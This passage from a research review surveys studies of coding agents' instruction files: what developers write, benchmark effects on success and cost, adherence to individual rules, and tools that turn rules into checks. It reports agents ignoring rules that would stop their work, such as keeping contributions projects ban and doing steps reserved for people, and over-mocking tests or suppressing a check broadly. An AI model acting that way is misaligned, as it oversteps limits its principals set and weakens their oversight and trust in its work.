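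Lines stating how long the code is meant to last are probably rare, but nobody knows how rare, because no group set out to look for them. The researchers built their categories from what they read, and Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues added two new ones when existing labels didn't fit. If many developers had written such lines, someone would likely have made a category for them. Some may still have been counted under broader categories. "This is a prototype", for example, would probably have gone under "System Overview", which applies to 59.0% of the files in Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' sample.

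The examples include exceptions. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues examined 50 sections on conventions and described five styles of writing: descriptive, prescriptive, prohibitive, explanatory and conditional. Their conditional example is "If you need to use reflection, use ReflectionUtils APIs" (reflection lets a program inspect its own code). A CLAUDE.md that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues quote leaves most performance tuning to the compiler, then lists the cases in which the agent should do it by hand. The conditions in both examples concern the code, so the agent can check whether they hold, but it can't check a developer's plans for a script.

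Some developers tell the agent to ask them about such gaps. One Cursor rule in Jiang and Nam's sample reads "Always ask clarifying questions when you don't have full context or understanding". The rule works only if the agent notices that something is missing. Jiang and Nam code it as an instruction about the model's behaviour, a category that appears in 36% of repositories. The category also covers instructions such as checking one's own work, so the share of repositories that request questions must be smaller.

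### Why developers write the files

None of these five papers includes a survey or interviews with the people who wrote the files, so the researchers infer motives from the text and its history. Jiang and Nam, for example, found slightly fewer directives to the model in projects that were already old when they adopted Cursor rules. They suggest that maintainers of older projects treat the rules as another piece of documentation.

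In a sample of 100 later changes to instruction files, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that a correction to an existing rule typically came about two days after the previous edit. They argue that someone tuning a prompt by trial and error would make several changes in one sitting, so these developers must be responding to new needs as the project goes on. The gap is consistent with that explanation, but also with a developer finding out two days later that the agent had misread a rule. Commit messages don't always give the reason for a change. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues cite one from the `rsyslog` project, "Agent shall no longer call stylecheck.sh", which records that the maintainers dropped a style check for agents but not why.

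Anthropic's documentation, as dos Santos and colleagues quote it, advises developers to add to the file when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when they find themselves typing the same correction again. If many people follow that advice, an instruction file is partly a list of repeated mistakes, and it will cover most fully the faults that developers notice quickly, such as odd formatting. This could help explain why the files so rarely mention security, though no one has tested the idea.

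Other lines may not reflect anyone's considered preferences. Jiang and Nam found that 28.7% of the lines in their sample were exact duplicates, some from shared templates and some from the documentation of other software. One of the copied rules is "Prefer iteration and modularization over code duplication". Another file still contains a chatbot's opening remark, "Okay, I can help you summarize this pattern for creating a new Cursor rule". Readers can't tell from the text of a copied rule whether the developer agreed with it or copied it only because it came with many others.

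Reading an instruction file also doesn't show whether an agent follows it. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found a lower rate of indentation errors in agents' new code in two repositories after the maintainers added a rule about indentation, but they rightly say this is too little evidence to establish a cause. Even an agent that follows a style guide may not write more correct code. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) detected no gain in correctness from real AGENTS.md files in three Python repositories.

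It is also unclear whose expectations the files record. In Sun and colleagues' large collection, 95.8% of the files had been handled by only one person each. One-person projects explain part of this figure, but not all of it, because they make up a smaller share of the collection. Dos Santos and colleagues studied popular repositories, which have more people to consult. They traced changes to instruction files through 383 pull requests, where colleagues can review a proposed change before it goes in, and found substantive discussion of the file among people in only 17. Most of the pull requests show no sign that a second person weighed the rule before it became an instruction for every task, though some teams may have agreed on their rules elsewhere, and a short, obvious change needs no debate.

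## Experiments that compare agents with and without a file

To find out whether an instruction file helps, researchers give an agent the same task with and without the file and compare the results. They usually take the tasks from a project's history. They reset the repository to its state just before a real change, ask the agent to make that change, and then run tests the agent can't see on its code. The agent succeeds if every test passes. The best-known collection of such tasks is SWE-bench, which draws on issues (bug reports and requests) from popular Python projects on GitHub.

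Most of these experiments find little or no effect on success. Their results on cost conflict, and their tests leave out much of what developers mean by quality.

### Effects on success

SWE-bench's projects have no instruction files of their own, so Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) built a second benchmark, CTXBENCH, for *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. It contains 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had committed an instruction file. The files average 641 words. The paper first appeared in February 2026, and the current version renames the benchmark and revises some results, so press reports from that month may give different figures.

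Four agents attempted every task once without a file, once with a file the agent had generated using its tool's recommended set-up command, and, on CTXBENCH, once with the developers' own file.

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
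| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4 percentage points. If the files had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered the average by about 2 points on CTXBENCH and half a point on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of the older SWE-bench. Chance could easily explain both drops.

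Calculating back from the p-value gives a plausible range for the true effect of the developers' files, from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6, so the result doesn't prove the files are useless.

The developers' files beat the generated ones by 4.2 points (p = 0.038). The 7% gap given in the paper's introduction is the relative difference. This result gives some support to Dos Santos and colleagues, who count a generated file that nobody revised as a fault. Generated files seem to fail mainly because they repeat what the agent can read elsewhere. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation from the repositories, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and outperformed the developers' files. The researchers left Claude Code out of this test to save money.

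Prakhar Khatri also found no measurable effect on success in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, and examined why more closely. The experiment ran newer models, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, on up to 17 tasks from three repositories (a package manager, a library for Google's Firebase service and a compiler called opshin). Each agent tried each task three times under each of three conditions: without a file, with the whole file in its prompt, and with a set of topic pages it could open as needed. There were 288 scored runs in total. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. Success was no higher with the topic pages.

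This experiment was too small to rule out even large effects. In Khatri's own simulation, it would have detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri read the failed attempts that came within four tests of passing and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge. In one opshin task, for example, the agent found the relevant rule in the code but connected the check incorrectly, a mistake that no general guide to the project would have prevented.

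A Firebase task is less clear-cut. The correct solution renewed a login token in advance, but the agent's code only retried after a failure. Khatri classifies this as a poor choice of pattern, but a team that always renews tokens early could have said so in an instruction file. The project's actual file didn't help. Claude Code solved the task in two of three attempts without it and one of three with it. Khatri leaves open whether a file containing the missing convention would have helped.

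### Random rules and prohibitions

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion, that almost any rules help. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 three times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. They kept the 58 tasks that the agent solved once or twice, since rules can't make a visible difference on tasks that it always or never solves.

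On those 58 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time without rules and 56.9% to 63.8% of the time with rules, depending on which of seven sets it was given. The content of the rules hardly seemed to matter. Rule files picked at random from GitHub did as well as carefully written ones, at 63.8%, and rules for the wrong kind of software, such as web-interface rules for a Python task, slightly outperformed rules for the right kind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having any instructions at all puts the model into a more careful mode.

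A simpler explanation is that the agent was unlucky in the baseline runs. None of the seven improvements is statistically significant alone, so the case for the rules rests on all seven being positive, which Zhang and colleagues calculate would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But that calculation treats the seven comparisons as independent, when all of them use the same baseline of one run per task. Bad luck in those runs would make every set of rules look good. When Zhang and colleagues later repeated the no-rules condition three times on the same tasks, the success rate averaged 60.3%. Two of the seven sets of rules did better than that, one tied and four did worse. In a further experiment on 35 tasks, the agent succeeded 65.7% of the time with 18 rules and between 68.6% and 74.3% without any. The paper's data are therefore compatible with rules having no effect on success.

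In one test, the researchers removed each of the 18 rules in turn. Removing "Do not refactor unrelated code or add unnecessary features" lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points, or seven tasks out of 35. Two other prohibitions, one against new dependencies and one against changes to unrelated files, seemed to help a little. The success rate rose when they removed any one of four positive instructions: read the relevant test files, follow the existing style, preserve backward compatibility, and handle edge cases. The researchers advise developers to write prohibitions.

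The rule against refactoring may well help, because an agent that rewrites unrelated code has more chances to break something. The evidence for the general pattern is weaker. Only that one rule had a significant effect, and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. The rule against new dependencies appeared helpful as part of the full set, but when it was the only rule, the agent failed 4 of 17 tasks that it usually solved.

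The scoring is a bigger problem for studying quality expectations, because SWE-bench gives full marks to even the smallest patch that passes its tests. Three of the four apparently harmful instructions, on style, compatibility and edge cases, are things developers commonly want. A developer who writes "handle edge cases" may want code for inputs that no test covers, and may accept some risk in exchange. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark that rewards broader changes might favour different rules. They also left out project-specific rules, which make up 65% of the 25,532 rules they collected, so their results can't show how a project's own expectations affect an agent's work on it.

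### Effects on cost

Instruction files made the agents on CTXBENCH more expensive to run. Generated files raised the average cost per task by 23% there and by 20% on SWE-bench Lite. The developers' files raised it by 19% on average, although the paper's text presents that figure as a maximum. GPT-5.2 had the largest increase, about 42%, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task.

Agents cost more to run with a file because they followed its instructions. They ran more tests and searched and read more of the repository. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file named it and almost never otherwise. They used the projects' own tools 2.5 times per task when the file named them and fewer than 0.05 times otherwise. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the advice on testing from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21% on CTXBENCH and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant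 change in success.

Descriptions of the code were less useful than these instructions. Eight of the 12 developer-written files contain an overview of the repository, but the agents did not reach the files they needed to change any sooner with an instruction file than without one.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found by contrast that the agent worked faster and wrote less with a file. They had Codex redo 124 small changes from ten repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell from 99 seconds to 70, and the median amount of text the model wrote fell by 17%. The total amount of text it processed did not change significantly, because an agent reads far more than it writes. The researchers looked through 50 tasks to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, but they did not test whether the code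 was correct, so some runs may have been faster because the agent did less checking.

| Study | Tasks | Change in success with a file | Change in cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | 138 | +2.4 points, not significant | Cost up 19% |
| Khatri, whole file in the prompt | 15 for Claude Code, 17 for Codex | +2.3 and −1.9 points, not significant | No consistent change |
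| Zhang and colleagues, seven sets of rules | 58 | +6.9 to +13.8 points against the first baseline, −3.4 to +3.5 against the second | Not compared |
| Lulla and colleagues | 124 | Not measured | Median time down 29% |

The choice of agent can't easily explain the disagreement over cost, since Codex with a version of GPT-5.2 took more steps and cost more in one experiment but finished sooner in the other. But Gloaguen and colleagues measured dollars and steps, while Lulla and colleagues measured seconds and tokens, the units of text that models process. An agent can finish sooner and still cost more if it reads more text. The tasks also differed. Lulla and colleagues limited each change to 100 lines in at most five files, and only used repositories whose AGENTS.md covered conventions, architecture and the purpose of the project.

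The file's testing instructions could matter more than any of this. Opshin's file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. In Khatri's experiment, Claude Code ran that suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the average attempt dropped from 45 minutes to 34. This result covers only five tasks and could be chance, and Codex showed no such saving. Still, it would make sense if instructions to do more checking added cost and warnings about slow commands saved time. Researchers could test this by grouping the repositories in the larger experiments by their testing instructions.

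Khatri proposes two other explanations, but neither is convincing. One is that the savings come from the mechanics of longer prompts, but a longer prompt shouldn't by itself make an agent faster. The other is that each experiment happened to use tasks of a difficulty that suited its agent. Difficulty depends on the agent, since six of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted were borderline for only one of them. But Khatri describes Gloaguen and colleagues' four agents as Claude models, and three of them were not.

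The developers' files added between 1 and 16 cents per task. That is trivial for a developer choosing between a file and repeated questions, because a question that takes two minutes costs $2 of a developer's time at $60 an hour.

### Tasks that leave little to settle

These experiments show less about quality expectations than their size suggests, partly because most of their task descriptions left little for an instruction file to add. Gloaguen and colleagues found many of the original issues too vague to test, so they had a model rewrite each one using the developers' solution. For a new feature, the model had to specify the inputs, outputs, edge cases and any required error handling, including the exact wording of messages.

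For the billing service's CSV export, a line in AGENTS.md about validation and clear errors would help the agent decide what to do with an invoice that has no customer. A task description in the style of CTXBENCH would already include the answer, so the agent would have it with or without the file.

Rewriting the tasks raised success rates much more than any file did. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested this on SWE-bench Lite, where GPT-5.2's success rate without a file rose from 57.0% to 70.8% and Qwen3's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the files, because the model that rewrote the tasks had seen the solutions, which nobody writing a standing file has. Still, it suggests that an answer about the task at hand helps a lot, which also favours asking the developer.

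If a precise description gives an agent the same information as a file, a file should help more when the description is vague. The same test weakly suggests this. Generated files changed GPT-5.2's success rate by −2 points and Qwen3's by +2 with the original descriptions, and by −4 and −2 with the rewritten ones. These differences are too small to rely on, and a file that an agent generates from the code can't contain expectations that only the developer knows.

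The other experiments have a similar limitation. Lulla and colleagues also had a model write their task descriptions, including acceptance criteria, from the finished changes. Khatri used the developers' own descriptions, which presumably left more open, and still found no gain. But developers write those descriptions to explain a change they have already made, so the descriptions may be more complete than the request that started the work. A better test would use the short requests that developers actually type, in repositories with carefully written files.

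### What hidden tests leave out

Even with vague tasks, success rates would not measure many quality expectations. Suppose an agent follows the sample file's instruction to "add or update tests for every change in behaviour". Writing and running those tests costs money, but the benchmark scores the code only with its own hidden tests. The extra tests therefore raise the measured cost, and they can raise the measured success rate only if they help the agent find a mistake that the hidden tests would also detect. A developer who wanted the extra tests might consider them worth a 19% increase in cost.

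Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers limit their files to instructions the agent can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions and non-functional requirements. This advice is sensible and fits their finding that agents follow instructions about tools. But their success rates don't measure whether the files get agents to follow those conventions or meet those requirements, and the researchers leave the security and efficiency of the code to future work.

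An agent that runs more tests doesn't necessarily write good ones. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits and found that coding agents are more likely than other contributors to add mocks, which are stand-ins for parts of the program. Mocks were added in 36% of agents' test commits and 26% of others', according to a summary in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026). Mocks are often useful, but a test that replaces too much of the program may pass even when the real parts don't work together. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) leaves open how good agents' tests are overall, and notes that neither coverage (how much of the code the tests run) nor known signs of poor test design can show whether tests would detect faults. An experiment on instruction files could measure fault detection directly by planting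 faults in the code and counting how many the agent's tests catch.

Code that passes its tests may still be hard to build on. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a program that reads job schedules and used names that exist only in an old version of Python. The developer defined replacements once for the whole module, while the agent changed only the lines its task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. When the agent later extended its own version, 8 of 10 tests failed because the old names were still undefined elsewhere. The same agent completed the later task when it started from the developer's version.

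*SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes similar cases. In one, the developers exempted a single known false alarm from a check, while the agent suppressed the check more broadly. Such differences can add up. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), agents' success on follow-up tasks was up to 13.1% lower when they built on agents' code instead of people's. A line in an instruction file might prevent some of this, but a benchmark that stops after the first task would not measure that benefit.

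Hidden tests are imperfect even as a measure of correctness. Most of the changes behind CTXBENCH came without suitable tests, so a model generated the tests. Gloaguen and colleagues reviewed the results and edited the tests for 25 of the 138 tasks, for example by removing a requirement for one exact error message. Removing it made the benchmark fairer, but the test no longer checks whether the message is clear.

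Generated tests can also be too lenient. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an experiment in which 229 patches from an older model passed generated tests, but 50 of them failed the benchmark's own evaluation. CTXBENCH's tests are probably better, because the model that wrote them had the developers' solution and people reviewed its output. Such errors would also affect runs with and without a file alike, so they are more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one.

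### An experiment that scores a convention

A few researchers have measured something other than whether code passes tests, most simply its length. In *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026), an automated search produced a set of rules that cut the average solution from 1,041 characters to 454 on 40 short programming tasks. A single section on brevity accounted for about 62 of the characters saved. The written rules clearly changed how the model wrote, although the model, GPT-4.1 mini, is old and shorter code isn't always better.

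Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, came much closer to testing a quality expectation. They chose six decisions that tests usually don't check, such as whether a program returns an identifier as a number (`1`) or as text (`"1"`), and whether it handles an error on the spot or passes it to a central handler. For each decision, they wrote hidden tests that check whether the code works and accept either option, and a separate program that records which option the agent picked, to show whether the code follows the convention.

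The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. They added a feature to a small web service for managing tasks and projects. Zhu and colleagues ran each combination 15 times, for 5,625 runs in all.

With all the relevant examples removed from the code, the four agents made the same choice on every decision in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code did the opposite, the agents copied it, again in 359 of 360 runs. In either situation, a line in an instruction file asking for what the agents already did would have added almost nothing.

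Next, the researchers tested rules that contradicted all the existing code, using two of the six decisions and two of the agents, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol. Without the rule, the agents did not adopt the new convention in any of 60 runs. With the rule in the project's CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, they adopted it and passed the hidden tests in all 60. They did equally well when the rule was in the task description. Zhu and colleagues then tried one of the decisions in four open-source repositories, where putting the rule in the file raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

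A benchmark based only on tests would have missed most of this. In a related comparison, agents received a written rule, a code example, both or neither, and 238 of 240 runs passed the hidden tests. But the convention appeared in none of the 60 runs without guidance, 38 of the 60 with only an example, and 59 of the 60 with only the rule. Sonnet 4.6 did not follow the example of a text identifier in any of its 15 runs, apparently because it weighed the example against the rest of the code. Developers who put examples in their files would benefit from stating the rule too.

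Agents in the experiment mostly copied the code closest to their work. When the files for the part they were extending used one convention and the files for a similar part used another, they followed the more distant files in only 13 of 1,079 runs. A written rule is therefore most useful when a team has improved its error handling in only one part of a program, because the team can't expect agents working on other parts to copy the improvement. Agents followed a rule in the instruction file even when every existing file contradicted it, so they would probably also follow one during a half-finished migration.

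However, the rules in this experiment were ideal. Each was definite enough for a program to check, applied directly to the task, and included a statement that it took precedence over the existing code. The published example refers to "the new endpoint", the feature the agent had to build, so it is more like a task instruction placed in a file than a standing default written months earlier for work no one could foresee. The results show that a file can convey a definite choice as reliably as the developer's own request. They don't show that it can do so for an instruction like "return a clear error", which Zhu and colleagues' method would need a reviewer instead of a program to check. In commits from real projects, where the rules are less ideal, Voria and colleagues found that agents followed some instructions consistently and others essentially never.

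## How reliably agents keep to individual rules

Zhu and colleagues' agents followed a written rule in all 60 runs, but the rule concerned one choice in a small feature. Most standing defaults apply many times in a single task. An agent told to "put type hints on every public function" breaks the rule if it misses even one. Researchers who score such rules individually find that agents often follow them only some of the time, even when the file is correct and in the model's context.

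### Length, position and layout of the file

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) used 1,650 runs of Claude Code to test a rule that no agent would follow by accident. Every new or changed function had to begin with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an audit system, and a program checked each function afterwards. Without a CLAUDE.md, the agents wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions. With one, the main model, Sonnet 4.6, complied about two-thirds of the time, and how the configuration files were arranged made little difference.

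| What McMillan varied | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule, in five steps from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| CLAUDE.md alone, with an AGENTS.md, or with an AGENTS.md and two subfolder files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in AGENTS.md: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

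None of these differences was statistically significant. The evidence for no effect is stronger for file length and contradiction, where a second analysis favoured no effect by about ten to one or more. For position and the number of files, McMillan could only rule out differences above roughly 6 percentage points. The result for length conflicts with Anthropic's advice that files over 200 lines reduce adherence. But the marker is an unusual request, and an agent might be more likely to miss an ordinary style rule among 500 lines.

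Compliance depended much more on the task. It was 83% and 84% on two tasks that needed only about one function each, 71% on a new analytics dashboard, and 45% on a reorganisation of an existing sidebar. Only one of the five tasks involved editing old code, so the 45% figure is weak evidence that agents forget rules when they do such work.

Compliance also fell as the agent wrote more functions, with each one lowering the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that complied 75% of the time on its first function would comply about 63% of the time on its eleventh. The actual decline was less regular. In two-thirds of the sessions with the rule, the agent left out the comment at least once. The first omission typically came around the fourth function, and the agent still added the comment to 55% of the functions that followed. On the dashboard task, compliance in one type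 of file dropped from 98% early in the session to 14% late in the session, but there was no overall decline on the task of adding a login system.

McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and hadn't planned to test for it, so it needs to be replicated independently. If it holds, a standing file is least dependable in long unattended sessions, where the developer relies on it most. An agent's assurance that it has read the rule is also weak evidence that it will comply. In sessions where the agent explicitly acknowledged the rule, it still left the comment out of 28% of functions.

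Opus 4.7 asked a question instead of writing code in 20 of 50 sessions without a CLAUDE.md, but in only 18 of 100 with one. The files also contained general project conventions, which may have answered some of the questions the model would otherwise have asked. However, almost all the questions came from two of the five tasks, and McMillan didn't design the experiment to study them.

### Wording and the number of rules

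*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording of the rule, which McMillan had kept fixed. The study added a similar marker rule for Python to 86 of the CTXBENCH tasks, as the last line of the developers' own instruction file. The direct version told the agent to add the comment to every function it added or modified. A second version gave the audit system as the reason, a third began "If you add or modify a Python function", and a fourth began "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment". A session counted as compliant only if every affected function had the comment, which is a stricter measure than McMillan's.

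| Model and agent | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Claude Code | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Qwen Code | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Qwen Code | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The conditional version did worse than the direct one for every model, and significantly worse for the first three, although both required the same work. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent can overlook a conditional rule more easily because it must first judge whether the condition holds. This is a problem for teams that want different quality standards for prototypes and production code, since they have to state a condition somewhere. If the condition depends only on which folder the code is in, a scoped rule may avoid the problem, because the program checks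 the path and the agent sees only a direct instruction.

In popular GitHub repositories, 74% of directives to agents come without a reason, according to a census that *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites. Giving a reason made no difference to compliance with Opus 5, lowered it with Sonnet 5 and raised it with gpt-oss-120b. These results give developers little ground for adding reasons merely to improve compliance. A reason might still help an agent recognise an exception, but the results don't test this because the marker rule had no exceptions.

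The poor results for the prohibition don't necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues' advice to write prohibitions, because the two experiments tested different kinds. "Do not refactor unrelated code" forbids an action, while Tsuchida and colleagues' sentence requests one in a roundabout way. Their experiment also tried only one sentence in each style, so the particular phrasing may explain some of the gaps. The differences between agents are harder to dismiss, so a team whose members use several tools can't assume that a rule that works in one will work in another.

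The more rules a file contains, the less likely an agent is to follow all of them, even if each rule is equally easy to follow. Tsuchida and colleagues cite the OctoBench benchmark, where agents complied with individual policies about 80% to 86% of the time. If an agent follows each of ten rules 85% of the time, independently, it follows all ten on only about one task in five. Extra rules may also make an agent less likely to follow each one. McMillan tested longer files but scored only one rule, so the results are only indirect evidence on this question.

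### Standards kept in another document

Many projects keep their standards in a contributing guide or a folder of developer documentation that the agent's program doesn't load automatically. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents look for such documents. They gave four agents 106 issues from 49 repositories with written rules for AI contributions. Some rules ban such contributions, and others require the contributor to disclose AI use, run certain checks, or leave a step to a person. Without a reminder, the agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in 12 of 347 runs, not counting AGENTS.md, which is loaded automatically. These runs produced 248 violations, and in 242 of them the agent never opened the file containing the rule.

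The rules were about contributions, but a testing standard in CONTRIBUTING.md would face the same obstacle, and the agent could hardly follow it except by coincidence. Mentioning that the document exists doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence to AGENTS.md saying that contributions must comply with the project's AI policy, disclosure rose from 17% to 31% with GPT-5.3-Codex and from 40% to 60% with GPT-5.5, but didn't improve with Sonnet 4.6 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Copying the rule itself into AGENTS.md worked better, and disclosure was 60% to 77% for every model except DeepSeek.

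The rule about running checks is closer to a quality expectation, and copying it into AGENTS.md had almost no effect.

| Model | Ran a required check, unaided | With the rule in AGENTS.md | Violations corrected after one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 8% | 27 of 27 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 92% | 2 of 2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 42% | 16 of 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54% | 46% | 13 of 14 |

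The paper concludes that reminders and placement improved both verification and disclosure, but only the correction message improved verification. Each percentage is based on about 25 runs, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from placement, and agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment did run more tests when they had an instruction file. Still, the agents here were evidently able to run the checks, and usually did once they were told what they had missed.

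Yang and colleagues also found that agents tend not to follow rules that would stop or undo their work. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases where it received a message that the project banned AI contributions. In 37 runs where a rule reserved a step for a person, no agent left that step alone without help. This result suggests that agents may not follow lines such as "Ask before you add a production dependency", although the sample is small and the agents may not have seen the rule.

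Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, covered a much wider range of expectations. They drew 823 rules from the developer documentation of 12 Python projects and had agents prepare complete contributions for 500 bug-fixing tasks. In one condition, the agents received the documents' web addresses and an instruction to consult them. They tried to fetch a document in 29% of runs and obtained any of its rules in 13%. In the other condition, the researchers put all the project's rules in one local file and told the agent to read it, which it did in 92% of runs. Average compliance rose from 57% to 66%, and the share of bugs fixed hardly changed. The gains with OpenHands, one of the two agent programs they tested, varied widely by subject:

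| Kind of rule | Documents elsewhere | Rules in one file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Tests and test style | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Documentation | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Code quality, such as passing the project's linters | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| Git and commit conventions | 63.4% | 90.1% |

Agents already follow most style rules without reading them, which supports Cursor's advice to leave out common conventions. They benefited most from rules they couldn't have guessed, such as whether to put an issue number in commit messages, which Django requires and Flask forbids. The small gain for tests is more disappointing, because agents still failed to meet about a quarter of those rules. In one run, an agent's patch passed every test but didn't use the form Django requires for checking true-or-false values.

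These figures may understate what an instruction file can do. The agent had to open the local file itself, so the rules arrived as tool output, which gets lower priority than instructions in models. The scoring is also approximate. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that 64% of their automatic checks only approximate the written rule, and reviewers rejected about 13% of a sample.

### From written rules to automatic checks

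If agents respond better to corrections than to standing rules, a program can supply the corrections. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a tool that converts an instruction file into checks and runs them while the agent works.

An instruction file might contain the line "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing". ContextCov keeps the headings with the line, and a language model rewrites it as a self-contained rule that backend tests must use pytest. The tool classifies this as a rule about commands, and a model writes a short program to enforce it. A wrapper then intercepts the relevant commands. If the agent tries to start a different test runner in the backend folder, the wrapper could block the command and print the rule.

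Style rules need a different kind of check. The instruction file for Microsoft's VS Code editor asks for parentheses around the parameters of an arrow function (a compact way to write a function in JavaScript) only when the language requires them. ContextCov generates a program that parses the code and searches for unnecessary parentheses. It would flag `(event) => {...}`, give the file and line, and suggest `event => {...}`. The agent can then correct the line before it finishes, and no language model has to judge the result.

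Sharma tested the tool on SWE-bench Lite with GPT-5.2, using AGENTS.md files that a model had generated from each project's documentation and settings. With only the file in the prompt, 67.0% of the final patches had no violations. With up to five rounds of feedback from the checks, 88.3% had none. When another language model reviewed the patches instead, the figure was 50.3%, so extra rounds of criticism don't help by themselves. The checks didn't harm the code's correctness, as the agent solved 57.3% of the tasks with them and 53.0% without.

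The 21-point gain comes partly from the scoring, because the same checks gave the agent feedback and judged its final patch. Some of those checks are wrong. Reviewers agreed with 83% of a sample of the violations that the checks found in existing code. An agent that passes every check may therefore be following a few requirements that aren't in the project's written rules.

"Keep it maintainable" is hard to convert into an automated check because it doesn't specify anything a program can look for. A model could turn it into a limit on function length, but an agent could meet the limit by cutting one clear function into three confusing ones. Sharma makes a similar point about "Ensure a clean architecture", but argues that the generated check at least shows the developer how a model has interpreted the phrase. ContextCov uses a language model to check rules that need judgement, such as VS Code's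 ban on using another component's storage keys, and issues only warnings for them.

A program may be able to check even a definite testing rule only in part, because it can more easily detect that the agent changed a test file than judge the quality of the test. Dang and colleagues began with 1,759 rules from project documentation. Only 989 concerned something that an agent's run would leave evidence of, and 823 remained after they removed recommendations and rules outside an agent's control.

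### Rules in real projects

Voria and colleagues used the same kind of conversion to study agents outside experiments. They matched 621 versions of real instruction files to 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in force, across 268 repositories. One language model extracted the instructions, and another wrote a script to check each instruction that could be judged from the changed files alone. This excluded instructions such as "Run the full test suite", because a commit doesn't show which commands the agent ran. Agents followed the remaining instructions more often than not, although compliance differed sharply between instructions.

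This is the most realistic evidence available, but it can't show how much the files changed the agents' behaviour because there was no comparison without the rule. Dang and colleagues' results suggest that agents would have followed many style rules anyway, so an instruction with a perfect score may only describe what the model does by default.

Some of the division may also come from the method. Each version of a file had only about ten commits, and many rules would apply to just a few of them. A rule that applies to a single commit can only score 0% or 100%. The standard for accepting scripts was also fairly low. For each instruction, the model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair obeying the rule and the other breaking it. Voria and colleagues accepted a script if it handled at least two pairs correctly and another script succeeded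 on largely the same pairs. A script that checks for the wrong thing could easily fail every commit, so agents may actually follow some of the instructions they appear never to follow.

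## Code quality in repositories with and without files

Commits from real projects can show whether agents followed a rule, but not what the code would have looked like without it. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this by comparing open-source projects that had committed configuration files for AI tools with projects that hadn't. After the projects began using coding agents, code complexity rose by about 53% in those without configuration files and 27% in those with them.

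This is the most favourable evidence yet that instruction files protect code quality. But the teams chose whether to write the files, and in the main comparison almost none had written them before they started using agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

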